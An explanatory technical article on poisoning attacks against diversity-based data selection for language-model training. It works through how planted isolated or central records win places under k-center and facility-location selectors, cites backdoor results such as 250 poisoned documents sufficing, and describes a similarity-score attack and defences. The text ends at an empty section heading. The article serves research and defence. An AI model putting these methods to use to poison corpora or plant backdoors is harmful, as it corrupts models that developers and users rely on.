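# Poisoning attacks on diversity-based data selection for training corpora

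## How diversity selection works and what an attacker can change

Developers pretrain a large language model on a huge body of web pages, books and code, then fine-tune it on a far smaller set of instructions paired with good answers. At either stage they usually have more text than they can train on, so they run an algorithm, the selector, over the candidate pool of all N available records and train on the k records it keeps. Many selectors score each record on its own, for example by how closely it resembles an encyclopedia article. Diversity selection uses a measure of similarity to score a record by what it adds to the records already chosen. It can therefore keep a mediocre page on a new subject over an excellent page on a subject those records already cover.

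Data poisoning means planting or altering training records to change what the trained model does. Some attackers want the model to repeat a false claim, while others want a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) points out that research on poisoning typically assumes planted records go straight into training. If a selector chooses the training data, a poisoned record first has to be selected. Diversity rules give attackers a way to achieve this, because a record unlike anything else in the pool can score very well under them.

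### From web page to training record

Most pretraining text starts in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and anyone who can write on a web page can in principle write into the archive. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text that a stranger posts in a comment section reaches a training corpus. They scanned 181,857 pages from a recent crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments they inserted in simulation, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13% of the scanned pages, and deduplication did not change the result. The simulated pipeline had no diversity selector, so this figure estimates how often posted text reaches the pool of candidates from which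 a selector would choose.

Attackers have a more direct route into fine-tuning data. Developers gather fine-tuning records from public datasets, synthetic generators and data vendors, so a malicious supplier can deliver poisoned records to them.

An encoder, which is a neural network, then turns each record into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), a paper on a language model for manufacturing text, used a small public encoder named all-MiniLM-L6-v2. This encoder accepts only short inputs, so the researchers split long documents into chunks of 512 tokens (word fragments) and averaged the chunk embeddings. Averaging probably matters when an attacker inserts poison into someone else's page. The comments that Graf and colleagues simulated averaged 37.5 words, which should barely change the embedding of a long article.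 The selector would then in effect keep or reject the page based on its original text.

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A full table of similarities has N² entries, which is workable for a fine-tuning pool of 50,000 records (2.5 billion entries) but not for a billion web documents (10¹⁸ entries). Large pipelines therefore often cluster the embeddings and compare records only within a cluster. The selector then fills the selection budget, which developers state as either the number k or the fraction b = k/N, and the model trains only on the chosen records.

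### Why developers want variety

Diversity selection is needed mainly because quality filters narrow the training corpus. A typical filter is a small classifier that keeps text resembling a reference collection, so it discards kinds of text that the collection lacks. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the embeddings of filtered text are concentrated in a few directions. One widely used filter, DCLM-fastText, kept so little code-related web text that models trained on its output did worse at code than models trained on a diversity-selected subset.

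The other reason to select for diversity is redundancy. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if documents are ranked by a score and the top k are taken, many of them would push the model's parameters in nearly the same direction, so the model would learn much the same thing from each. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a pipeline for web-scale pretraining data, reports single clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents in which up to 99.96% were duplicates in meaning. *SEDD* (2025), a paper on fast deduplication, notes that duplicates waste computation and that near-duplicates in both the training and the test data inflate a model's scores.

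The simplest remedy is to remove near-duplicates by meaning, an approach that goes back to SemDeDup (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023). *ManufactuBERT* first removed exact and near-verbatim copies by comparing word patterns. It then embedded the remaining documents, sorted them into 1,000 clusters, and deleted any document within a distance of 0.15 of another in its cluster. NVIDIA's *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) used a similar procedure for video, with 10,000 clusters. It removed about 30% of the training data and kept the higher-resolution clip when two matched. The threshold, rather than a fixed budget, determines how much data survives deduplication. A hard cutoff, often a cosine similarity of 0.95, also deletes useful documents just above it. The *CuraWeb* pipeline replaces the cutoff with a weighted vote for pairs between 0.90 and 1.00.

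Cluster-balanced sampling draws similar numbers of records from each cluster, so that a subject with a million pages does not swamp a subject with a thousand. A similar method estimates how crowded each region of the embedding space is and samples a smaller share of records from the crowded regions. Ma and colleagues object that even spacing does not guarantee variety, because evenly spaced points can all lie on a flat sheet and leave the rest of the space empty. They prefer methods that measure the spread of the whole subset. An earlier method of this kind, DiSF, from *Combatting Dimensional Collapse in LLM Pre-Training Data via Diversified File Selection* (2025), greedily picks files that even out the variation across directions, but it requires a lot of computation.

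Their own method, Leverage Score Sampling, scores a candidate embedding z against the n embeddings already chosen, stacked as the rows of a matrix X:

ℓ(z) = zᵀ (XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹ z

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The score equals the proportional growth in the determinant of the bracketed matrix, effectively a squared volume, when z is added. Equivalently, it is a sum over the principal directions of the chosen set, where each term is the candidate's squared component along a direction divided by that direction's share of the set plus λ. With the recommended λ of 1/(100d), where d is the number of dimensions, a direction along which no chosen record has a component gets about a hundred times the weight of one with an average share. The algorithm works through the corpus in batches. It starts each batch with a few random picks, then repeatedly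 adds the highest-scoring records and updates the matrix.

Ma and colleagues' method gave modest gains over random choice when they trained models of 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens of web text. Its average accuracy over seven language tasks was 48.17% with half the pool selected and 48.91% with 40% selected, compared with 47.66% for random choice in both cases. Density-based sampling did slightly worse than random choice with half the pool selected, at 47.51%.

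Fine-tuning work relies more on two older objectives, facility location and k-center. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025) uses both as baselines for choosing which prompts to send for expensive human or model answers.

### Facility location, k-center and the greedy algorithm

Facility location takes its name from the problem of siting warehouses near customers. Every record in the pool is a customer, every chosen record is a warehouse, and the objective adds up how well the nearest warehouse serves each customer:

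F(S) = Σᵢ max { s(i, j) : j ∈ S }

The sum runs over all N records i, S is the chosen set, and s(i, j) is the similarity between records i and j. A high value means that records across the pool have similar records in S, with each part of the pool weighted by how many records it holds. The sum also includes planted records, so an attacker who adds records changes both what S needs to cover and which records are available to choose.

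The function is submodular, which means that an item helps less the more items the set already holds. Formally, for any sets A ⊆ B and any record x outside B,

F(A ∪ {x}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {x}) − F(B).

The difference on each side is the marginal gain of x. The inequality holds for facility location because adding x raises customer i's best similarity only by the amount, if any, by which s(i, x) exceeds it, and that best similarity never falls as the set grows. For the same reason, adding a record never lowers F, so F is also monotone.

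The k-center objective looks at the worst-served record instead of the sum. It asks for the k records that minimise

R(S) = maxᵢ min { d(i, j) : j ∈ S },

where d is a distance. Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues (2025), in *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature*, a survey centred on image classification, list it among the standard ways to build a coreset, a small subset meant to stand in for the whole dataset. Because a single remote record can determine the maximum, k-center is sensitive to outliers, and *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* presents facility location, which averages over all records, as the answer to that weakness. The survey, for its part, names robustness and the filtering of outliers as open problems for the whole field.

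Finding the best subset exactly is infeasible for large pools under either objective, so selectors build the subset one record at a time. For facility location, the greedy algorithm computes the marginal gain of every remaining record, adds the record with the largest gain, and repeats until it has k records. For k-center, the greedy rule repeatedly picks the record farthest from its nearest already chosen record. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes this k-center rule on text embeddings, starting from a random record, but uses it to pick varied test questions rather than training data.

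Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value if the objective is monotone and submodular, the empty set has value zero, and the only constraint is a fixed budget of k records. At any step, adding all k records of the optimal set would close the gap between the greedy set's value and the optimum. By submodularity, their separate gains add up to at least their joint gain, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of the gap by itself. Greedy selection picks the record with the largest gain, so each step closes at least that much. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the optimum, which is never more than 1/e.

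Several selectors maximise the logarithm of a determinant, and whether that objective is monotone, as the guarantee requires, depends on how the developer writes it. *Bandit Guided Submodular Curriculum for Adaptive Subset Selection* (2025), which chooses training batches, uses the determinant of the chosen records' similarity matrix. It correctly calls this objective non-monotone, because adding a near-copy shrinks the determinant towards zero. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* adds the identity matrix first, so each new record can only enlarge the determinant and the guarantee holds. The k-center rule has a different guarantee. If the distance obeys the triangle inequality, the greedy radius is at most twice the smallest achievable radius.

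Neither guarantee protects against poison, because both compare the greedy subset with the best subset of a pool that includes the planted records, under whatever similarities the pipeline uses. A selector can therefore meet its bound comfortably even when an attacker's records fill a large part of the budget.

### What attackers want and what they can do

An attacker may want the selector to keep poisoned records so that the model learns a false claim or a backdoor, which is the goal in most of the experiments on language models. Another attacker may want to crowd out useful records, for instance by planting a bland near-copy of a valuable document and relying on the deduplication rule to keep the copy instead of the original. The crudest aim is to lower the overall quality of the subset by getting junk selected, so that the developer pays for training and gets a weaker model. Graf and colleagues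 similarly distinguish adversaries who want to reach a model's users from those who want to damage the model itself.

The easiest power to obtain is adding records, which requires a supplier's account or a website that accepts comments. Altering the features or the similarity scores is a much stronger power, because it requires access to the stored embeddings, the encoder or the table of similarities. An attacker who can run a copy of the selector can test many candidate records and submit the ones that score best. Ren and colleagues assume an attacker who can score candidates with the selector itself or a faithful copy, but who cannot modify the selector, the fine-tuning procedure or the clean records, or see which records the selector finally kept. They argue that these assumptions are consistent, since a copy ranks the attacker's candidates against each other but does not reveal the cutoff,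 which also depends on everybody else's records. However, their selectors mostly score quality, difficulty or influence on the model, so a candidate's score does not depend on the other records. Under diversity selection, a record's gain depends on what else is in the chosen set, so a copy is less informative without a good approximation of the rest of the pool.

Attacks on selection tend to rely on three assumptions, and the evidence for an attack is stronger when more of them hold in practice.

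An attacker can plausibly learn the similarity metric and rely on it staying fixed when developers use a public encoder and publish their settings, as with *ManufactuBERT*. This is much less plausible when similarity comes from the gradients of the developer's own unreleased model, or when the developer changes encoders between runs.

The attacker is assumed to know the selection budget, k. Published pretraining experiments often use round fractions such as 40% or 50%, which an outsider could guess. An attacker who aims for the early places doesn't need the exact figure, because the greedy order does not depend on k and a larger budget only adds later items from the same list.

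Developers vary in whether they audit the selected data. NVIDIA built a search engine over the whole *Cosmos* training set to debug its data, and the *CuraWeb* developers checked clusters by hand. Both were looking for ordinary defects rather than sabotage, but they might well have noticed a large group of odd records from one source.

### Survival rate and enrichment factor

Two numbers describe what a selector does to poison, and a developer who knows which records are poisoned can compute both before training anything. Suppose m of the N records in the pool are poisoned, so that the poisoning rate is r = m/N, and suppose p of the poisoned records end up among the k chosen. The survival rate is p/m. The enrichment factor, in the definition that Ren and colleagues use, is the poisoned share after selection divided by the poisoned share before it:

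E = (p/k) / (m/N)

The selector concentrates poison when E is above 1 and dilutes it when E is below 1. Random selection gives 1 on average. Rearranging the fractions gives E = (p/m) / (k/N), which is the survival rate divided by b, so E exceeds 1 exactly when poisoned records survive at a higher rate than clean ones.

For example, a pool might contain 100,000 records, 1,000 of them poisoned, with a selection budget of 15,000 records. If 600 poisoned records survive selection, the survival rate is 60%, the poisoned share rises from 1% in the pool to 4% in the selected set, and E is 4.

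E has a ceiling. No more than all m poisoned records can survive, so the survival rate is at most 1 and E is at most 1/b. Nor can more than the whole subset be poisoned, so p/k is at most 1 and E is at most 1/r. Hence

E ≤ min(1/b, 1/r).

In the example, the ceiling is 1/0.15, or about 6.7, and the attacker reaches it when every planted record is selected. If poison made up 20% of the pool and the selector kept only 10% of the pool, the ceiling would be 5, reached when the selector kept only poison.

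Raw enrichment factors can mislead when comparing selectors, because the maximum depends on how much of the pool each one keeps. A pretraining selector that keeps half the pool can at most double the poisoned share, while a fine-tuning selector that keeps 5% can multiply it by up to twenty. An enrichment factor of 1.9 is therefore close to the worst possible result for the first selector but mild for the second.

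### Why the number of survivors matters too

Poisoning can work even when the poisoned documents are a tiny share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught a simple backdoor, which made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In fine-tuning, too, success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

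The figure of 250 does not hold in every setting. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviour as low-stakes, and the experiments did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic safety training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more demanding behaviour that had to survive several later rounds of training. In their experiments, 2,500 documents produced only a weak effect, and success rose with both the poisoning rate and model size.

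For simple backdoors, however, a low enrichment factor gives little assurance of safety. Suppose an attacker plants 10,000 documents in a large pool, and the selector keeps half of the pool but only 2.5% of the poison. E is then 0.05, so the filter looks excellent, but 250 poisoned documents still go into training.

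## How planted records win places: a worked example

A reader can run both greedy algorithms by hand on an invented pool of 1,000 records. The pool holds 600 clean records on one subject (group A), 397 on another (group B) and 3 records planted by an attacker, so the poisoning rate is 0.3%. The distances and similarities are also invented, and they are far tidier than those of any real corpus.

### Isolated records under k-center greedy

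*Leveraging Open Knowledge for Advancing Task Expertise in Large Language Models* (2024) describes k-center greedy as a favoured way to sample for diversity from large pretraining and fine-tuning corpora, so this example uses it. Every A record is at position 0 on a line, every B record is at 10, and the planted records are at 30, 50 and 70. The algorithm starts from an A record and picks the record farthest from it, the planted one at 70. The record at 30 is now 30 away from its nearest chosen record, the one at 50 is 20 away, and the B records are 10 away. The algorithm therefore picks the record at 30, then the one at 50, and only then a B record.

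With a budget of 4, the method selects one A record, all three planted records, and nothing from group B, which is almost 40% of the pool. The poisoned share rises from 0.3% to 75%, so E is 250, the maximum for this budget. This is also the best possible subset of four under the k-center objective, because it leaves the B records 10 away from their nearest chosen record, while any subset missing a planted record leaves that record at least 20 away.

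The result changes if all three planted records sit at 30. The algorithm picks one of them, and the other two are then at distance zero from it. It picks a B record next, after which every remaining record is at distance zero from a chosen one, and the fourth place depends on how the software breaks ties. Diversity selection therefore suppresses copies, whereas a selector that scores each record on its own would give three identical records the same score and usually keep or reject all three. To win several places under k-center, an attacker has to keep the planted records away from each other as well as from the clean data.

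Let D be the largest distance between any two clean records, and suppose each of m planted records is more than D away from every other record in the pool. A selection budget of m + 1 is then enough to include all m planted records. Once the subset contains one clean record, every other clean record is at most D away from it, so any remaining planted record is farther away and is selected before them. In the example, D is 10 and each planted record is at least 20 away from every other record.

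An attacker has less room to place distant records among real embeddings than on a line. Many pipelines scale each embedding to length 1, so no two records can be more than 2 apart, and the distance between records with cosine similarity s is √(2 − 2s). If A and B records have a similarity of 0.2, they are about 1.26 apart. A planted record at right angles to all the others is 1.41 from each of them, so the algorithm still picks all three planted records before B, but by a much smaller margin. Real corpora also contain very odd clean records, such as garbled pages and tables of numbers, which compete for the same early places.

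### Isolated records under facility location

Facility location uses similarities instead of distances. Let each clean record have a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.95 to the others in its group and 0.2 to records in the other clean group. A planted record has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0 to every other record.

The first A record has similarity 1 to itself, 0.95 to the 599 other A records and 0.2 to the 397 B records, so its marginal gain is 1 + 569.05 + 79.4 = 649.45. A B record would gain only 497.2, so the A record is selected first. The best B record then raises its own similarity by 0.8 and that of 396 others by 0.75, for a gain of 297.8. After that, another clean record gains only 0.05, by raising its own similarity from 0.95 to 1. Each planted record gains 1, because nothing in the subset resembles it.

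| Pick | K-center greedy | Distance to nearest chosen record | Facility location | Marginal gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (start) | – | A | 649.45 |
| 2 | Planted, at 70 | 70 | B | 297.80 |
| 3 | Planted, at 30 | 30 | Planted | 1.00 |
| 4 | Planted, at 50 | 20 | Planted | 1.00 |
| 5 | B | 10 | Planted | 1.00 |

Facility location selects none of the three planted records with a budget of 2 and all three with a budget of 5, which gives an E of 200, again the maximum. It covers the large groups first and selects isolated records only when the remaining clean records would add little.

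Copies help the attacker slightly more under facility location than under k-center. If the three planted records are identical, the first one selected serves three customers and gains 3, while the other two gain nothing. Copies can therefore move one record up the order, but the attacker would need 298 of them, or 23% of the enlarged pool, to beat the first B record. *DIVINE* (2021), a paper on choosing influential training points, notes that facility location does not explicitly prohibit redundancy. A near-copy has only a small gain, but it can still be selected once every other gain is small too.

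In a real corpus, the gains from clean records would fall much more slowly than in the example, because a large subject contains many smaller ones. A record that improves the similarity of 40 others by 0.1 gains 4 and is picked before any isolated record. *Submodlib* (2022), which documents a software library for submodular selection, shows the effect on 48 points in a plane. With a budget of 10, facility location picked the cluster centres first and the outlier last, so a smaller budget would have left the outlier out. Disparity-Sum, an objective that adds up the distances between chosen points, picked the remote corner points first. Isolation therefore works well against selectors that reward distance but less well against facility location, where it depends on a large budget.

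### A central record

An attacker can also plant a record in the middle of a group. In this version of the example, a single planted record replaces the three isolated ones. It has a similarity of 0.97 to every A record and 0.2 to every B record, so its gain at the first step is 1 + 582 + 79.4 = 662.4, compared with 650.42 for a clean A record. Facility location picks it first, as the representative of group A, so it is selected even with a budget of 1.

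The value of 0.97 is geometrically plausible. If many embeddings of length 1 all have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, each has a similarity of about √0.95, or 0.975, to the average direction of the group. The clean records are scattered around that average and none lies on it, so a record planted close to it is more similar to each of them than they are to one another. This advantage grows as the clean records become less similar. If their similarity to each other is 0.5, each has a similarity of about 0.71 to the average direction.

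The planted record also crowds out the group it represents. Once it is in the subset, a clean A record can add only 0.03. The algorithm picks a B record next, and the other B records can then add 0.05 each, so they all go ahead of the A records. A budget of 398 would contain the planted record, the whole of group B and no clean A records. An outcome this extreme depends on the example's tidy numbers, but in general, the better the planted record covers a group, the less the selector gains by keeping other records from it. Some developers also weight each chosen record by the number of records it represents, so this one would count about 600 times in training.

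K-center greedy, starting from an A record, would pick the same planted record last. Measured as √(2 − 2s), the planted record's distance from any A record is 0.24, while clean records in the same group are 0.32 apart. *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami* (2024), a survey of data selection for fine-tuning, describes herding as choosing records so that the average of the subset matches the average of the pool. Herding would therefore be vulnerable, because it favours a record planted near the overall average.

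Research on search systems suggests that attackers can build central records, at least for images and sound. Some items, called hubs, naturally lie close to an unusually large number of others in an embedding space. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, made hubs deliberately by averaging the embeddings of 100 sample queries and then slightly adjusting an ordinary image until its embedding approached that average. One such image became the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 text queries, while the most common natural hub was the top result for 102. They could also aim a hub at one concept, which is closer to capturing group A.

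This evidence is about retrieval and may not carry over fully to text, because an attacker can change an image's pixels almost invisibly but can't alter a text without changing its words. Zhang and colleagues point out that comparable attacks on text retrieval have needed passages of meaningless text, which a reader or a quality filter might notice. A bland overview of group A's subject with one false claim might get near the centre without such passages, though how near would depend on the encoder.

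### What the attacker has to know

The outcome depends most on the metric. Suppose the developer switches encoders and the planted records land at 4, 5 and 6 on the line, between the two groups. K-center greedy, starting from A, now picks B second and the record at 5 third. The planted records at 4 and 6 are each 1 away from that record, so if group A had some width, say from −2 to 2, its clean records would take the next places. A new encoder could also place the planted records close together because they all carry the same payload. The suppression of copies would then leave the attacker with one place.

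An attacker may be able to exploit even a metric that comes from the developer's own model. *3DS* (2024), a method for adapting language models to medicine, first filters records by difficulty and then runs k-center greedy on embeddings taken from the language model's internal states. It embeds only the instruction, not the answer, so an attacker could use an unusual question to isolate a record and hide the payload in the answer, provided the record still passed the difficulty filter. Projects that publish their data are easier to study. Graf and colleagues note that Olmo, DCLM and FineWeb disclose their exact data sources and share their curation tools, but add that nobody has yet analysed how much this knowledge would improve an attack.

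The metric also includes shortcuts in the software. To save computation, *Submodlib* can keep each record's similarities to a fixed number of nearest neighbours and treat the rest as zero. Suppose each record keeps ten similarities, including the one to itself, and the lists divide the clean groups into separate blocks of ten. Choosing one A record then covers only its own block, so facility location makes 100 clean picks before it reaches an isolated record. The shortcut helps the central record, however. It is the nearest neighbour of every A record, so it appears on all 600 of their lists and keeps a gain of 583, while the gain of a typical clean A record falls from 650 to about 9.

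The budget matters less. Under k-center, the subset contains one planted record at a budget of 2, two at a budget of 3, and three at any budget from 4 upwards. Raising the budget to 100 lowers E to 10, but the subset still contains the same three planted records. Under facility location, an isolated planted record is not selected if the budget runs out before the algorithm has covered the clean groups, while a central one is selected at any budget.

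Choosing the first record at random does not protect against isolated planted records in this example. With a budget of 4, k-center greedy selects all three planted records and one clean one, whether it starts from A, B or any of the planted records. If it starts from B, it selects nothing from A, which has 600 records.

Some pipelines start from data the developer already has. In *Success is in the Details* (2025), a paper on training models to write code, k-center greedy treats the whole base dataset as already chosen and adds the new records farthest from it. If the base data covers A and B, every clean candidate in the example is redundant and the first three records added are all planted. With one A record already in the subset, the central record's gain under facility location drops from 662 to 12, because it improves the similarity of 599 records by only 0.02 each. A record from B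 is now selected before it, but its gain is still larger than that of every remaining clean A record.

Random sampling inside the algorithm offers little protection. Stochastic greedy, which *Submodlib* includes for speed, draws a random sample of (N/k) log(1/ε) records at each step and adds the best one, where ε is a small error tolerance. With N = 1,000, k = 100 and ε = 0.01, each sample has about 46 records. A given isolated record will probably be missing from any one sample, but there is only about a 1% chance that it is missing from all of the roughly 98 samples drawn after the algorithm has covered A and B. When it does appear, it ranks above every clean record in the sample.

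### Discarding isolated records first

The obvious defence is to remove outliers before selection. In the line example, a developer could delete every record whose nearest neighbour is more than 15 away. This would delete all three planted records, and k-center greedy would then cover A and B with its first two picks.

Rare legitimate data looks the same as planted data. If the pool's only page in a small language were at position −20, the rule would delete that page too. Developers adopt diversity selection largely to keep such records, and they cannot tell from distance alone whether a remote record is legitimate or planted. Versions of k-center that tolerate outliers face a similar problem, because they leave a set number of points uncovered. Ding, Yu and Wang (2019), in *Greedy Strategy Works for k-Center Clustering with Outliers and Coreset Construction*, prove one guarantee that requires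 every real cluster to be reasonably large compared with the number of outliers, which they consider usual in practice. That assumption seems doubtful for web text, where many subjects have only a handful of pages.

An attacker can also get past the filter by planting more records. If the attacker plants two identical records at each of the positions 30, 50 and 70, each has a neighbour at distance zero, so all six pass, and k-center greedy then takes one from each pair. A stricter developer might require ten records in a place. The attacker would then need 30 records to get three selected, but the filter would also delete every genuine group of fewer than ten. Deduplication before the filter would catch exact copies, so the attacker would have to write variants that differ enough to escape deduplication but still count as neighbours. This takes more work but looks feasible for someone with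 a language model.

Rare subjects are also where planted records can most easily outnumber clean ones. Graf and colleagues warn that attackers may find it easier to saturate the available text in lower-resource languages. In a language with 20 genuine pages, a few dozen planted ones would no longer look isolated, and one of them could become the group's representative. If a developer reserved places for small languages, planted records could take some of them.

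An outlier filter that ranks records by isolation would remove the central record last, because its similarity to its nearest neighbour is 0.97, compared with 0.95 between clean records in a group. A better check would count how often each record is another record's nearest neighbour, since the planted record is the nearest neighbour of all 600 A records. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) develops a similar kind of detection for systems in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. According to the paper, however, existing corrections for natural hubs give limited defence against hubs aimed at a specific concept, and a record placed at the centre of one group is a hub of that type. Facility location is also designed to select central records, so a developer who deleted all of them would lose many of the best representatives.

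### Tests on real data

A limited search found no published experiment that tests isolation or centrality against k-center greedy or facility location on a text corpus. In the closest work on text, Ren and colleagues tailored poisoned fine-tuning records to particular selectors. One of their six selectors, InsTag, is based on the diversity of topic tags, but they treat every selector as a fixed ranking, so their results cannot show how much suppressing copies would limit an attacker.

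Some evidence on k-center comes from images. In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) ran k-center greedy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, after poisoning 5% of it with a faint overlaid picture as the trigger. They conclude that requiring full coverage of a dataset makes a selector more likely to include poison. Their attack did not shape the poisoned images to look isolated or central, so the experiment is better evidence about ordinary poison than about poison designed to be picked by a coverage-based selector.

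## Altering similarity scores: an attack on submodular data summaries

In June 2026, a group of researchers published an attack that changes the similarity scores the selection algorithm uses, so that the algorithm chooses a worse subset. The attack leaves the algorithm itself unchanged and adds no records, unlike the attack in the worked example, which adds records without changing the existing scores. The attacker wants to lower the quality of the subset, which the researchers call a summary, rather than get any particular record into it.

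### An objective with probabilities

The selector maximises facility location minus a penalty for redundancy:

f(S) = Σᵢ max { s(i, j) : j ∈ S } − (λ/n) Σ { s(i, j) : i, j ∈ S, i ≠ j }

Here n is the number of records in the pool and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the main experiments, the pool had 50 records and the selector kept 5. Five records form 20 ordered pairs, so with λ = 1 the penalty could not exceed 20/50, or 0.4. Summaries of the real data scored about 38, so for summaries this small the objective is almost entirely facility location.

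Gradient methods need quantities that vary smoothly, so the researchers replace the yes-or-no choice of each record i with a probability xᵢ. The multilinear extension of f, written F(x), is the average value of f over random sets that include each record i independently with probability xᵢ.

Suppose two records are identical, and a summary gains a value of 1 from including either or both. If each has a probability of 0.5, a random set contains at least one of them 75% of the time, so F is 0.75. Raising the first record's probability adds value at a rate of 0.5, because the second record is missing half the time. If the second is certain to be in the set, that rate falls to 0. This is an example of DR-submodularity (DR stands for diminishing returns), which means that raising one record's probability never increases the rate at which another record adds value. The multilinear extension of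 a submodular function always has this property.

The selection algorithm starts with every probability at 0 and takes T steps. At each step, it finds the k records that increase F fastest and raises their probabilities by 1/T, skipping any record that would lower F. The selector then keeps the k records with the highest probabilities.

### The m(1 − 1/e) guarantee

The redundancy penalty means that adding records can lower f, so the usual greedy guarantee does not apply. The researchers use a weaker condition, m-weak monotonicity, which limits how much value extra records can destroy:

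f(A ∪ B) ≥ m f(A) for all sets A and B.

Adding records never lowers the value if m is 1, but can reduce it by up to 60% if m is 0.4. To find a suitable m, let ρ be the largest share of the coverage term that the penalty can cancel in any set. Coverage never falls as a set grows, so f(A ∪ B) is at least (1 − ρ) times the coverage of A, which is at least (1 − ρ) f(A). Hence m = 1 − ρ works.

The penalty is heaviest for large sets. If every record has similarity 1 to itself, the penalty for the whole pool cancels a share of coverage roughly equal to λ times the average similarity between records. In the worked example's pool of 1,000 records, that average is about 0.59, so with λ = 1 this method gives an m of about 0.41.

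With weak monotonicity, the algorithm achieves at least m(1 − 1/e) times the best possible F, minus a small error that shrinks as T grows. The proof resembles the one for ordinary greedy selection. Adding the optimal solution to the current one might lower the value, but not below m times the optimum, so each step closes 1/T of the gap to that level. *Using Partial Monotonicity in Submodular Maximization* (2022) had already proved the same ratio for ordinary greedy selection and showed that a randomised version guarantees m(1 − 1/e) + (1 − m)/e. With m = 0.41, the two guarantees are about 26% and 48% of the optimum.

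The new guarantee covers the probabilities, not the k records the selector keeps. Two near-copies can both have high probabilities, and the selector keeps the top k without accounting for their overlap.

### The attacker's problem

The attacker adds a matrix of changes, v, to the similarity matrix. Every altered similarity must stay between 0 and 1, and the size of v must stay within a budget. The researchers measure that size as the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm), the square root of the sum of their squares (ℓ2), or the largest absolute change (ℓ∞).

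These budgets are not comparable. A pool of 50 records has a matrix of 2,500 entries. With an ℓ1 budget of 2, the attacker can cut two entries from 1 to 0. The attacker can shift every entry by 0.04 with an ℓ2 budget of 2, and by 0.5 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5.

The attacker knows the objective and the limits on the selection, and can query the selector for values and gradients, but cannot edit the probabilities or the final summary. A single v has to damage ten summaries at once, each drawn from its own pool. The attacker therefore solves

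min over v of max over i and xⁱ of Fᵢ(v, xⁱ),

where Fᵢ is the objective for pool i after the change and xⁱ is that pool's set of probabilities. For any given v, each selector looks for its best summary. The attacker looks at whichever summary has kept the highest value and chooses v to make that value as low as possible.

The attack algorithm alternates between the two sides. It runs the selection algorithm on all ten altered matrices, finds the pool with the highest value, and changes v in the direction that lowers this value fastest. If v then exceeds the budget, the attack algorithm moves it back to the nearest permitted matrix. In the main experiments, it runs for 30 rounds and then averages the matrices it has tried.

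The method extends earlier work on single targets. In *Minimax Optimization*, Adibi, Mokhtari and Hassani (2021) developed the approach of alternating gradient steps with greedy selection for monotone objectives, and proved that guaranteeing a ratio better than 1 − 1/e is computationally intractable. *Boosting Gradient Ascent for Continuous DR-submodular Maximization* (2024) reports a similar attack on a matrix of film ratings, including a version with a non-monotone objective.

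The attack has its own guarantee that the highest remaining value is at most 1/(m(1 − 1/e)) times the lowest that any permitted v could achieve, plus a small error. Even with m = 1, that factor is 1.58, which is too loose to be very informative for small budgets. For example, an ℓ1 budget of 2 can lower a value of 38 by at most 2, so an attacker who changed nothing would meet the guarantee.

Another problem is that the min-max objective measures value on the altered similarities, whereas a developer cares about coverage under the original ones. If an attacker subtracted 0.1 from every similarity and none fell below 0, every summary of k records would lose the same amount of value and the best one would stay the same. In their evaluation, the researchers avoid this error by scoring the attacked summaries on the original matrix. Their attack may still use part of its budget on changes that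 lower the altered score without changing the selection.

### The defender's problem

The defender reverses the order and looks for probabilities x that hold up under the worst change. Since the defender may not know how the attacker will measure the budget, the problem includes J types of attack, each with its own matrix vʲ and a weight wⱼ, where the weights add up to 1:

max over x of min over w and v¹, …, vᴶ of Σⱼ wⱼ F(x, vʲ) + (λᵥ/2) Σⱼ ‖vʲ‖² + (γ/2) ‖w − 1/J‖²

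The minimisation puts more weight on the types of attack that hurt x most. The last term pulls the weights towards equality, so that the defence is not tuned to one type alone. The middle term penalises large changes by the imagined attacker, which gives the inner problem a single solution that gradient descent can find quickly.

At each step, the algorithm updates the imagined attacks, computes the weights, and then raises the probabilities of the records that add value fastest under those attacks. It reaches at least m(1 − 1/e) times the best worst-case score, minus a small error. That score includes the two extra terms, so the guarantee does not directly bound how much coverage survives a real attack.

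### How much damage the attack did

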